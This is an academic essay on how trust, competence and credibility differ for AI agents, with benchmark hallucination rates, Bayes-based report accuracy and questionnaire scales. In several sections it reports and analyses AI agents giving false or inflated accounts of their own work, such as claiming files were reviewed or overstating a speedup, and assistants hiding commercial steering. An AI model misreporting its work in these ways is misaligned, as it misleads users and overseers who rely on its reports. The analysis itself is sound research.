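While engineers studied control rooms, computer scientists began to design software assistants for ordinary users. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Pattie Maes of MIT described programs that would sort a person's email, schedule meetings or select news. Maes saw two main problems, competence and trust. In *Brains or Beauty* (2017), Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski summarise the competence problem as how an agent decides when to help users and what to help them with, and the trust problem as how to make sure users will trust the agent with those decisions. Lecture notes from Brandeis University describe the trust problem more practically, as how to make the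 user feel comfortable delegating.

The two existing ways of making an agent each had trouble with both competence and trust. Users could write their own rules, for example for sorting mail, but the agent was then only as competent as those rules, and trusting it meant trusting one's own programming. Alternatively, an engineer could give the agent a large store of expert knowledge, as in UCEgo, a program that helped people use the Unix operating system. This took an enormous amount of work, and the knowledge was then fixed. Users also might not know the limits and workings of an agent that somebody else had programmed.

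Maes proposed an agent that starts with very little knowledge and learns from its user. It watches what the user does with each message, looks for patterns and takes correction. It can also ask other users' agents what they do in similar cases, to learn faster. As the agent becomes more competent, the user's trust can grow too, because the user sees what the agent has learned. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes said in a 1995 interview held in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions.

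The design also let users decide how much to delegate. The agent calculated its confidence in each prediction, and the user set two thresholds. If the confidence was above the lower threshold, the agent suggested an action and waited for approval. If it was above the higher one, the agent acted by itself, and the user could ask for a report of what it had done. A cautious user could set the higher threshold too high for the agent to act by itself in the first few weeks, then lower it once the suggestions were nearly always right.

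Maes used "competence" to mean how well the agent decides and "trust" to mean the user's comfort in letting it decide. Neither term concerns whether the agent tells the truth, so her distinction differs from the one between competence and credibility. Her agents did make reports, but programs of that kind list what they have logged, so a false report would have been a bug.

Trust needs separate attention from competence. Yuksel and colleagues had people answer questions with suggestions from animated assistants that were either more or less reliable, and had either very attractive or average faces and voices. They expected reliability to affect trust more than attractiveness did, but it did not, and users' ratings suggested that attractiveness might matter more. The attractive voices also sounded more human, which could account for part of the effect. Ratings of the assistants' accuracy followed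 a similar pattern, so looks and voice seem to have affected users' beliefs about competence as well as their feelings.

### Systems that talk

Machines made claims long before chatbots existed. A cockpit alarm, for example, signals that something is wrong, and pilots learn to ignore one that goes off too often for no reason. But an alarm's designer decides in advance what it can report, and engineers can test each warning against the condition it is meant to detect. A conversational assistant can make claims about nearly anything, including what it has just done, why it did it and how sure it is. Nobody can test all these claims beforehand, and the user often has nothing else to go on.

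According to Kelly and colleagues, a 1997 US National Research Council study of computer interfaces for ordinary citizens distinguished credibility (trusting a system's content) from reliability (trusting the system to function). It also listed privacy and authentication (trusting what the system reports about its users). Kelly and colleagues drew their own list of the twelve main dimensions of trust from the research literature, and included reliability, competence and reputation. They left out credibility, which was perhaps reasonable for air traffic control in 2003.

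*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* gives more reasons why the older account fits chatbots badly. Industrial operators have formal training, standard procedures and a fair idea of what their machines can't do, and their trust grows as they check the machines' performance. Chatbot users usually have none of this. They may take fluent, relevant sentences as a sign of intelligence and reliability, and a polite tone as a sign of accuracy. The essay concludes that trust in chatbots often forms faster than trust in industrial automation, and is often higher and less well calibrated. It bases this on earlier research and does not compare the two groups directly.

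A working group on conversational agents brought honesty back into the discussion of trust. *Definition, conceptualisation and measurement of trust* (Porcheron, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines trust much as Lee and See do, but includes sincerity, honesty, integrity and benevolence, as well as competence and reliability, among the qualities that can make a trustee trustworthy. It also distinguishes between the trust a person needs to start a conversation, to share information, to rely on a recommendation and to keep coming back. Sharing information involves a risk that a pump did not pose, because a traveller who gives a chatbot personal details may worry about where those details will end up even if its answers are perfect.

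Their "reliance trust" covers any effect of the conversation on what users believe or do outside it. It includes both accepting a statement, as when a traveller believes the assistant that the 8.15 is full, and delegating a task, as when a traveller lets the assistant buy a seat on the 9.15.

### What researchers mean by trust now

Recent reviews show no agreement on a definition. Al-Othmani and de Vries (2025), in *Trust in trust*, reviewed work on conversational agents designed to win users' trust. They found that the studies drew on many different theories and varied widely in what they changed about the agent and how they measured trust. Researchers did not always explain how the theory, the change and the measure were connected. Two studies of "trust" in a chatbot may therefore concern different beliefs.

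In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers on AI in general, published between 2018 and 2025 at two AI ethics conferences. Seven defined trustworthiness through ability, benevolence and integrity, and an eighth added predictability. The reviewers also compared the papers with an international standard for trustworthiness and found that 21 dealt with transparency, 12 with accountability and 12 with explainability, but only 3 with reliability, which engineers have long favoured. They listed papers by their reasons for studying trustworthiness, with 24 under trust and 3 under promoting honesty.

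These figures describe what people who write for ethics conferences care about, and a sample from engineering journals would probably look different. Transparency is also a poor substitute for honesty, because a company can publish a great deal about how its assistant works while the assistant still reports bookings it has not made. Mehrotra and colleagues also complain that the field confuses trust, which is a state of mind, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system.

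Even researchers who start from the same three qualities interpret them differently. Fike et al., writing about decision-support AI, interpret ability as accuracy and reliable performance, benevolence as alignment with the user's goals or with ethical standards, and integrity as legitimacy or institutional backing. McKnight and colleagues had replaced integrity with reliability, while Fike et al. treat reliability as part of ability. Integrity does not clearly include telling the truth in either version.

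Psychologists have been more willing to keep the moral side of trust. A review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues includes among its principles that trust in AI is about both morality and performance, and that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct. The distinction between morality and performance is similar to the one credibility researchers draw between honesty and expertise, though morality covers more than honesty, since an assistant could always tell the truth and still treat some travellers unfairly.

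### Whether a machine can be honest

McKnight and colleagues left honesty out for a principled reason. To lie is to say what one believes to be false in order to mislead, and to be benevolent is to wish somebody well. A machine with no beliefs or wishes can do neither, so a traveller who calls the booking assistant honest is mistaken. Some philosophers go further and argue that people can only rely on an AI system, not trust it, because trust requires a being that can feel goodwill or answer for what it has done.

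An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, suggests that people expect trust to go both ways with other people but not with machines. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Participants who thought they had a human partner delegated more if they believed that others found them untrustworthy, but this belief did not affect delegation among those with the automatic controller.

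However, trust does not have to be mutual. eCampusOntario's *The Elephant in the Room* points out that people speak of trusting governments, companies and animals, which may not know that the people trusting them exist as individuals. This answers the claim that a trusted party must be aware of the person who trusts it, but not the claim that it must have intentions, since governments and companies consist of people who have them.

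One reply to the objection is that users judge machines to be honest or dishonest anyway. Lee and See expected people to attribute intentions and motives to automation more often as it became more sophisticated and took on human features such as speech. Because credibility is something people perceive, researchers can ask whether an assistant seems honest without first settling whether it has a mind. The answers may help explain why people believe the assistant, but they can't show that the word "honest" applies to it.

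Sheridan wanted designers to take such judgements seriously. He applied six moral scales from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt to automation and argued that they will matter more as machines become more human-like, though he had no data to test this. Haidt's scale from fairness to cheating includes honesty. Sheridan's version covers whether the automation is consistent, avoids demanding too much of its user and warns the user when a request is beyond its abilities. This partly reduces honesty to consistency, but the warning keeps one part of honesty, which is missing when an agent claims to have finished a job it could not do.

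The other reply concerns the people behind the machine. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. Porcheron and colleagues accordingly treat trustworthiness as usually belonging to the service provider rather than the chatbot, and *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* compares a chatbot to a skilled salesperson whose goals the organisation sets. Harper and Weber, in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, similarly connect the public's trust in automated decisions with its trust in the institutions that use them. In a 1995 interview that Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes predicted that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something they did not want.

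This reply works well for an assistant that favours expensive tickets because its maker earns a commission on them, since somebody chose that and the traveller can blame them for it. It works less well for an assistant that misreads an error page and reports a confirmed seat. Its makers did not write the false report and may have tried hard to prevent it. They can be honest while their assistant keeps making false reports, so believing the company is not enough to justify believing the assistant. But the company is dishonest in the ordinary sense if it knows how often the reports are false and hides this from travellers, whatever one thinks of the assistant.

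## Where competence and credibility come apart, in argument and in measured performance

Researchers often distinguish trust from credibility, but they draw the distinction in different ways. Some contrast a system's ability with its truthfulness. Others contrast the system with the information it gives, a lasting expectation with an immediate judgement, or depending on something with believing it. These distinctions lead to the same conclusion in simple cases but not in others, so it matters which one a researcher uses.

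### Four ways of drawing the line

Suppose the bank declines the traveller's card and the booking assistant correctly reports that it could not get a seat on the 8.15. The traveller believes the report, buys a ticket at the counter and decides not to use the assistant for the next trip. On all four contrasts, trust is low and credibility is high. The assistant could not book the seat but told the truth about it. The traveller has a low opinion of the assistant but accepts its message, expects little of it next month but believes it today, and no longer depends on it but still believes what it says.

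After using the assistant for a year, the traveller might think, "It often fails to get me a seat, but it tells me the truth about my bookings." The belief that it tells the truth could count as trust or as credibility, depending on how one defines the two terms.

| Line drawn by | Trust | Credibility | The belief that the assistant tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The system is able | The system is truthful | Credibility |
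| Object | Concerns the system | Concerns its information | Trust |
| Time | A lasting expectation | A judgement now | Trust |
| Response | Depending on it | Believing it | Credibility |

McKnight and Kacmar distinguish trust in the people behind a website from the believability of its information. This distinction works for websites, because a conscientious museum can still have last year's opening hours on its page. It works less well for an AI agent's report on its own work. A traveller who doubts the statement "your seat is booked" doubts that the assistant booked it, so it is hard to judge the information without judging the system.

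Fawzi and colleagues use time to distinguish credibility from trust. They define credibility as a judgement made now about content, and trust as concerning an unknown future. But beliefs about ability can also be brief. The traveller may think the assistant can't book anything this morning because the railway's website is down. A reputation for truthfulness, meanwhile, can last for years. Time separates the judgement of a single message from longer-lasting opinions, which can be about competence or honesty.

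Rieh and Danielson come closest to distinguishing trust from credibility by how people respond when they observe that people may find a source credible without acting on it. People also act on information they don't fully believe. *Credibility and Computing Technology* describes a study in which drivers did not reject a car's navigation system even when as much as 30 per cent of its information was wrong. Tseng and Fogg thought that people would abandon a cash machine with a similar error rate. The drivers can hardly have believed every direction, but a wrong turn usually does little harm. This distinction separates reliance from belief, but leaves open whether the belief is about the system's skill or its honesty.

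The distinction by quality is the closest to the one between competence and credibility. Everett and colleagues draw a version of it between performance and morality. Its weakness is that it splits credibility, which includes expertise on the Yale definition. A researcher who uses it compares competence with honesty and leaves out the part of credibility that depends on knowledge.

Two researchers can therefore agree that trust and credibility differ and still disagree about what to call the same belief. For AI agents, it is clearer to ask how often the agent completes the task and how often its report is true. Both questions concern the system and can be about the past or the future, and a researcher can answer each from records.

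### What a good informant needs

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that to be worth believing, a speaker must be both sincere and competent about the matter in question. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely made the statement, it would be true. Fricker also argues that hearers should watch for signs that either quality is missing, rather than believe people by default.

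This kind of competence is only the ability to make true statements about the matter, so it is as narrow as the Yale psychologists' expertise. On Fricker's account, the booking assistant can fail the traveller in three ways. It may be unable to book the seat, it may be unable to tell whether the booking went through, or it may know that a cheaper seat is available and say that there isn't one. Only the first failure leaves its reports as believable as before.

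Sincerity is the harder condition to extend to machines, since it means saying what one believes. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose the term "quasi-testimony" for statements by machines, which people can learn from even though the machines are not speakers in the full sense. Unlike human testimony, they argue, a machine's statements are scripted in advance by its designers for a limited context. This is true of a ticket machine, but conversational systems now answer questions on almost any subject in words that nobody scripted. Freiman and Miller also list a difference that does not depend on how well a machine talks, which is that human speakers have moral worth and machines do not.

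Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) offers a way to avoid the problem of sincerity. Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus. Her pupils still learn biology from her. Lackey concludes that the test is the reliability of a speaker's statements, whatever the speaker believes. By that standard, one can ask whether the assistant's reports of a confirmed seat tend to be true without deciding whether it believes anything.

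However, the pupils can rely on this teacher only while she keeps to the syllabus. If the school dropped it, her lessons might change immediately, while a sincere teacher's lessons probably wouldn't. Likewise, an assistant's record of true statements is a good guide to its next statement only if the causes of that record persist, and a change to the software or to its maker's commissions could remove them.

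### Two invented agents

An example with invented figures shows how a more capable agent can give less accurate reports. Agents A and B receive the same 100 tasks, and both always report success when they succeed. They differ in how often they fail and in how often they report a failure as a success.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90 | 60 |
| Failures | 10 | 40 |
| False reports of success | 8 | 2 |
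| All reports of success | 98 | 62 |
| Share of those reports that are true | 91.8% | 96.8% |

Agent A is far more capable than agent B, but its user has less reason to believe it when it reports that a task is done. About one in 12 of its reports of success is false, compared with one in 31 of agent B's. Credibility is a user's judgement, so these figures measure only how much the reports deserve to be believed. Users who never check the reports may believe both agents equally.

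The calculation needs two quantities. Let *a* be the share of tasks an agent completes, and *g* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. A task then has a chance *a* of ending in a true report of success and a chance (1 − *a*)*g* of ending in a false one. The share of reports of success that are true is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*).

For agent A, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.918, and for agent B, it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.968. The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem, which doctors use to work out how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease.

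If an agent never reports a failure as a success, *g* is zero and all its reports of success are true, however few tasks it completes. If it always reports success, *g* is one and the formula gives *a*. Its reports are then worthless as evidence, because the user could have predicted them before the agent started. Between these extremes, a higher success rate can offset less accurate reporting of failures. Suppose agent A had reported success on 3 of its 10 failures. Then 90 of its 93 reports of success would have been true, the same share as agent B's 60 out of 62, but agent A would have misreported 30 per cent of its failures and agent B only 5 per cent. Users therefore need to examine an agent's failures separately to learn how it reports them.

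A less believable agent can be the better one to use. If an agent reports that it failed to book a seat, the traveller loses a little time at the ticket counter. Call that loss *r*, and call the loss from an unreported failure, which the traveller discovers on the train, *c*. Over 100 bookings, the traveller loses 2*r* + 8*c* with agent A and 38*r* + 2*c* with agent B, so agent A is better as long as *c* is less than six times *r*. If a visit to the counter takes ten minutes, the traveller should prefer agent A unless the loss from an unreported failure is more than an hour. Someone who checks each booking against the railway's confirmation email can catch the false reports in time, which strengthens the case for agent A.

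Users may not weigh a computer's errors in proportion to their seriousness. *Credibility and Computing Technology* describes one early study in which large errors hurt a computer's credibility more than small ones, but not proportionally, and another that found no difference.

### Accuracy and guessing in real models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test that allows the same calculation for the models behind chatbots. The original test had 6,000 questions taken from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It was designed to measure how many facts a model recalls and how well it recognises the gaps in its knowledge.

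The firm released a revised version, v1.1, in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, leaving 3,000. Models answer without tools such as web search. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

In this test, the task is to know a fact, and a definite answer is in effect a claim to know it. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, can stand for *a*, and Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" can stand for *g*. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines that rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. The formula then reduces to correct answers divided by correct and incorrect answers together. It leaves out partial answers, some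 of which may also mislead.

A hallucination rate of 50 per cent means that a model gives wrong answers to half of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that half of its answers are false. If a model answers 65 questions in 100 correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the other 35, 17 or 18 of its answers are false, or about one in five of its definite answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives both figures for two of Google's models. It gives only one for each of two Anthropic models, but the other can be calculated from Artificial Analysis' net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The net score is 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column applies the formula, and "about" marks figures calculated from the net score.

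| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of definite answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 76% |

Among the four models, the more a model knows, the less belief its definite answers deserve. Fable 5.1 knows the answers to 20 more questions per hundred than Argon does, but about 25% of its definite answers are wrong, compared with 4% of Argon's. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and the formula doesn't require this pattern. If two models guess equally often when they don't know, the one that knows more also gives the more believable answers.

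Argon also has a net score of 46, the same as Fable 5.1, because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Anyone harmed more by a wrong answer than helped by a right one should therefore prefer Argon to Fable 5.1. Argon is a better choice than Carbon only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right one does good, because Carbon gives ten more correct answers per hundred questions and only two or three more wrong ones.

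On the older version of the test, too, the model with lower accuracy was more often right when it gave a definite answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reported an accuracy of 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 50 per cent for Argon, with hallucination rates of 51 and 15 per cent. By the formula, 77 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's definite answers were right, and 87 per cent of Argon's. Argon's hallucination rate then fell from 15 to 4 per cent between the two versions of the test, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved. Because the questions changed, this does not show that Argon improved, but it suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends partly on what people ask it, so a single rate describes that tendency poorly.

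These figures also do not predict how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, because the firm chose difficult questions and did not let the models look anything up. A person who asks about train times with web search switched on should get far fewer false answers.

### Agents' reports on their own work

The formula also fits the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, though reporting on a finished job may call for different skills from answering a question. The agents opened every file in about a third of runs, and in about a fifth of the rest they admitted that they had not. If agents that opened every file never reported a gap, then only 37 per cent of the reports with no admitted gap came from runs in which the agent had opened every file. Not mentioning a gap is not quite the same as claiming success, and the figure combines twelve models. Still, a user who took such a report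 to mean that the agent had opened every file would have been wrong more often than not.

Some reports are harder to score because the results come in degrees. For example, an agent asked to halve a program's running time might cut it by a tenth but report that the program is now nearly twice as fast.

Someone who read only the report would think the agent is a better programmer than it is, and the company would have to time the program itself to correct that impression. When a system's own account is the main evidence of its ability, a false account misleads readers about its competence, even if they never ask whether the system is truthful.

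### Whether believability is only skill at reporting

One could object that credibility is just another competence, since reporting is a task that an assistant can do well or badly. Fricker's account gives this objection some support, because it makes competence one of the two conditions for being worth believing.

Even if the objection is right, a user still has to judge two abilities that can change separately. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) compared that model with its predecessor on the older version of the test. The hallucination rate fell from 88 to 50 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 53 per cent. By the formula, the share of definite answers that were right rose from about 56 to 69 per cent. A user who considered only how much the model knew, which had hardly changed, would wrongly have seen no reason to believe its answers more than before.

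Calling both task completion and truthful reporting "competence" can also hide a choice about what counts as success. If success means completing the task, agent A succeeds 90 times in 100 and agent B 60 times. If it means either completing the task or admitting failure, agent A succeeds 92 times and agent B 98 times, so B ranks higher even though it completes fewer tasks. A user choosing between them still needs both success rates for each agent.

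The objection also leaves out the difference between being unable to report truthfully and being able to but not doing so. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, sensible candidates answer every question, even when they know they're guessing. With a penalty, they leave some blank, though they know just as much and are equally aware of what they don't know. A model may guess because it can't recognise its own ignorance, or because its training rewarded it for answering anyway. The hallucination rate counts wrong answers from both causes in the same way. Researchers could begin to separate the two by giving a model the same questions under different penalties. If it gave fewer wrong answers when the penalty was higher, without losing many right ones, at least some of its guessing was not due to a lack of skill.

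Greater skill also does not prevent false reports that serve somebody's interest. An assistant designed by its maker to steer travellers towards expensive trains may already write reports very well, and improving that skill would only make the false ones harder to spot.

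## Whether questionnaires can tell the two apart

An agent's records can show that it does a task well and reports on it badly, but not whether its users hold separate beliefs about its competence and its credibility. Researchers mostly study those beliefs with questionnaires. When people rate human experts, they distinguish knowledge from honesty fairly well. When they rate AI systems, their answers about honesty tend to correlate with their answers about competence, and researchers have sometimes dropped the honesty items as a result. Few questionnaires include a question about whether people believe what a particular system has told them.

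### How researchers build and test a scale

A scale is a set of items whose answers researchers combine into a score. To build one for the booking assistant's competence, researchers would define competence, write more items than they need, try them on a group of travellers and drop those that are unclear or don't fit the rest. They would then test the remaining items on other travellers. Some items are statements, such as "this assistant is capable", and travellers mark how much they agree. Others are pairs of opposites, such as "competent" and "incompetent", and travellers mark a point between the two.

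Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together. A high alpha does not show that the scale measures only one thing. A scale might have six items on competence and six on honesty, with answers that correlate at 0.6 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. Its alpha would be 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent, even though the score mixes two judgements.

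Factor analysis can reveal separate groups of items, such as one about competence and one about honesty. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why the answers to several items vary together, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. In the simplest case, two items on the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings. For items on different factors, the correlation is that product times the correlation between the factors. If every item loads at 0.9, "capable" and "skilled" correlate at 0.81. If the competence and honesty factors correlate at 0.4, "capable" and "honest" correlate at only 0.32, and the two groups are easy to see. But if the factors correlate at 0.95, "capable" and "honest" correlate at 0.77, and one factor describes the answers almost as well as two.

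In an exploratory analysis, researchers infer from the answers how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In a confirmatory analysis, they fix the grouping beforehand and check how well it reproduces the correlations in a new sample, often comparing it with a single-factor model.

Splitting one factor into two never makes the fit worse, so researchers need more than a better fit to show discriminant validity. One further test, Fornell–Larcker, requires the average squared loading of each factor's items to exceed the squared correlation between the factors. In the example, the average is 0.81, so factors that correlate at 0.4 pass (the squared correlation is 0.16) and factors that correlate at 0.95 fail (0.90). Another test, HTMT, divides the typical correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. Researchers often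 want the result to be below 0.85.

People may be able to tell competence from honesty even when their answers about the two are strongly correlated. A traveller who likes the assistant may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Travellers may also never have seen the assistant be competent but dishonest, or honest but incompetent. Separate factors can likewise appear when people don't hold separate beliefs. If all the competence items are worded favourably and all the honesty items unfavourably, people who tend to agree with any statement will help to produce two factors. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing only the assistant's skill or only its honesty and then checking which score changes.

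### The same words in different scales

Researchers who study trust and those who study credibility often ask about the same qualities. Jian, Bisantz and Drury grouped words that people associate with trust in machines, then published the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale in 2000. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, call it the most widely used questionnaire of its kind. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) introduced the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. It adapts the division into ability, integrity and benevolence to experts people encounter online.

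*Source Credibility Measures* reproduces McCroskey and Teven's 1999 scale from credibility research, along with its scoring. The scale has six pairs of opposites each for competence, goodwill and trustworthiness in the narrow sense. Appelman and Sundar's scale in *Measuring message credibility* (2016) has only three items, on which respondents rate how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a piece of news.

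The table compares some of the items. Where a scale has parts, it gives the part to which the item belongs.

| Item | Trust in automation | Muenster inventory | Source credibility | Message credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| competent | – | expertise | competence | – |
| intelligent | – | expertise | competence | – |
| honest | – | integrity | trustworthiness | – |
| moral, ethical | – | benevolence | trustworthiness | – |
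| can trust, trustworthy | yes | – | trustworthiness | – |
| reliable | yes | – | – | – |
| deceptive, has integrity | yes | – | – | – |
| accurate, believable | – | – | – | yes |

The Muenster inventory and McCroskey and Teven's source credibility scale overlap so much that the same answer can count as evidence about trust in one study and credibility in another. They also group some words differently. For example, rating an expert as ethical raises the expert's benevolence score on the Muenster inventory but the trustworthiness score on the source credibility scale.

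None of the scales for judging a source or a machine contains the word "believable". The automation scale comes closest, with an item about suspicion of "the system's intent, action, or output". A traveller who agrees with it could doubt the assistant's motives, its bookings or its reports, and the researcher would not know which.

### Credibility scales from 1951 to 2018

*Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) reviews how communication researchers measured credibility over nearly seventy years. The reviewers narrowed 6,851 search results to 181 articles, which contained 259 scales. Of these, 125 measured the credibility of sources, 74 of messages and 60 of media such as television or the internet. The reviewers excluded articles on the credibility of services and technologies, so the review provides little evidence about how people judge a machine that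 does a job.

Only 79 of the 181 articles defined what they measured, and only 34 of those definitions referred to the specific kind of credibility in question. The scales drew on 198 different items, 123 of which appeared only once or twice. Some, such as "sexy" and "sociable", describe a general impression of a person more than a reason to believe them. The appendix, *Reviewing Credibility Measures in Media Research*, breaks down the use of each item.

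| Item | All scales (259) | Source (125) | Media (60) | Message (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trustworthy | 123 | 74 | 18 | 31 |
| accurate | 97 | 27 | 27 | 43 |
| believable | 78 | 23 | 24 | 31 |
| expert | 49 | 42 | 3 | 4 |
| honest | 44 | 41 | 3 | 0 |
| competent | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

"Trustworthy" was the most common item, although people can take it to mean either honest or dependable. "Believable", which is closest to the definition of credibility, appeared in fewer than a third of the scales. No message scale used "competent", which is reasonable, since a text has no skills. Researchers who compare a source's competence with a message's believability therefore change both the object and the quality that people judge, and either change could explain a difference between the two scores.

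Most of the scales could not separate competence from honesty because they measured credibility as a single quality. Only 50 of the 259 scales had more than one dimension, and 43 of those measured the credibility of sources. The most common dimensions were trustworthiness and expertise (or competence), with little agreement on a third.

Hanimann and colleagues also ran a cluster analysis, which groups scales that use similar items. The clusters did not match the three objects being rated (sources, media and messages), which suggests that researchers do not have a separate vocabulary for each. The largest cluster contained 156 scales, including 66 per cent of the source scales, 64 per cent of the media scales and 62 per cent of the message scales. A cluster of 68 scales, with items such as "accurate" and "complete", also mixed all three. Only the smallest cluster covered a single object. Its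 17 scales measured sources, mostly individuals online, and largely followed McCroskey and Teven.

These clusters describe researchers' wording rather than people's answers. Researchers often asked about a newspaper and a newspaper story in the same terms, but readers may still have judged them differently. The reviewers themselves want to keep sources and messages as separate categories and drop media as a third.

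Few of the researchers had checked whether their scales measured what they were meant to. Only 28.4 per cent of new or adapted scales came with a validity test such as a factor analysis. Alpha values were high, averaging 0.87, but a scale that mixes several judgements can also have a high alpha. The samples were also narrow. Students took part in almost half of the studies, and only 16 articles used random samples of citizens.

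### Knowledge and honesty in human experts

The Muenster inventory provides better evidence, because Hendriks and colleagues tested it on three samples and changed what people knew about the expert. In the first two studies, 237 and then 345 people, mostly young and well educated, read a blog entry by an invented scientist about a drug meant to improve thinking. They rated the scientist on pairs of opposites, and their ratings formed three factors, which were expertise, integrity and benevolence. Expertise correlated with integrity at 0.51 in the first study and 0.63 in the second, so the two could be distinct. Integrity and benevolence were harder to separate, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.71. The researchers removed the pair "reliable–unreliable" because it loaded on two factors. Software researchers had used reliability in place of integrity, but here it did not belong clearly to either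 knowledge or honesty.

In the third study, 137 participants rated six possible authors of a blog entry on neurology. One author was a professor and another had studied medicine for only three semesters. Two others differed in integrity. One published all his data for others to check, while colleagues had reported the other for withholding findings that contradicted his earlier results. The last two differed in benevolence. The table gives the difference in average ratings, on a seven-point scale, between the better and the worse author of each pair.

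| What differed between the authors | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 2.57 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Integrity | 1.15 | 3.53 | 3.28 |
| Benevolence | 1.17 | 3.26 | 3.99 |

A lack of knowledge hardly affected ratings of honesty, but signs of dishonesty lowered ratings of expertise by more than a point. The drop in expertise ratings could be a halo effect, or participants may have reasoned that a good scientist does not hide results. Either way, they clearly separated expertise from integrity. They may have done so more readily than in ordinary life because they could compare all six authors.

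*Pre-service teachers' perceived value of general pedagogical knowledge for practice* reports that other researchers found the same three factors when people rated the writers of texts about teaching. But the inventory's questions are only about the expert. A participant could rate the professor as competent and honest without believing the blog entry, and the score would not show that disbelief.

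### Scales for AI systems

Researchers have recently tested or developed several scales for measuring trust in AI. McGrath and colleagues examined the Trust in Automation Scale with modern AI systems and shortened it to three items. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a scale that separates trust based on reasons from trust based on feelings. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, used a survey and interviews to build a scale for generative AI.

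| Scale | Participants | Factors | Belief in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 270 in each of two studies | favourable items; unfavourable items | only in the item on "intent, action, or output" |
| Cognitive and affective trust | 151, then 44 and 168 | cognitive; affective | "believable", but about the agent |
| Trust in generative AI in China | 934, in two groups | instrumental; relational; transparency | no direct item |

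Each participant in the studies by McGrath and colleagues read about a good or a bad version of one AI system. One system was a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. In the performance study, the bad version had suggested a plan with poor reception and too little data. In the integrity study, the bad version had put paying companies' plans at the top of the list without saying so.

Average trust in the assistant was 5.03 out of 7 when it had performed well and 3.38 when it had performed badly. It was 5.09 when the assistant had shown high integrity and 2.83 when it had shown low integrity. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a low score whether a person thinks the assistant is incompetent or dishonest. The stories also did not fully separate competence from integrity, since the hidden sponsorship left the user with a plan that cost more than necessary.

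One of the two factors contained unfavourable items, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other contained favourable ones, including both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Two items about honesty were therefore on different factors, so the factors did not correspond to competence and honesty. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the split may be due to the items' wording, and treat the scale as a measure of overall trust.

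Their three-item version asks whether people are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. They take the lack of an item on integrity as a sign that performance matters most to users. But they picked items that correlated strongly with the total score and with people's intention to follow the system's recommendations. This method favours general statements of confidence, and "has integrity" is an odd thing to say of an app. Integrity still affected people's trust in later studies, where about 90 people per study rated the assistant on the short version. The honest assistant scored 5.30 and the dishonest one 2.92, a gap nearly as large as that between the competent assistant (5.22) and the incompetent one (2.66).

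The scale by Shang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people distinguish competence, honesty and believability, because it includes all three. Participants rated human and AI agents in short stories, for example about medical diagnosis or tutoring, on 33 pairs of opposite words. The ratings formed two factors, one cognitive and one affective. "Competent" loaded on the cognitive factor at 0.90, and "honest" and "believable" at 0.69 each. The affective factor contained words such as "empathetic" and "caring". Ratings of competence, honesty and believability therefore went together and were distinct only from ratings of warmth, and even those two factors correlated at 0.78.

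The study's design partly explains this result. The stories presented some agents as good and others as bad, and the researchers pooled the answers. If people rate good agents high on every item and bad agents low, the items will correlate even if people could tell the qualities apart in a less one-sided case.

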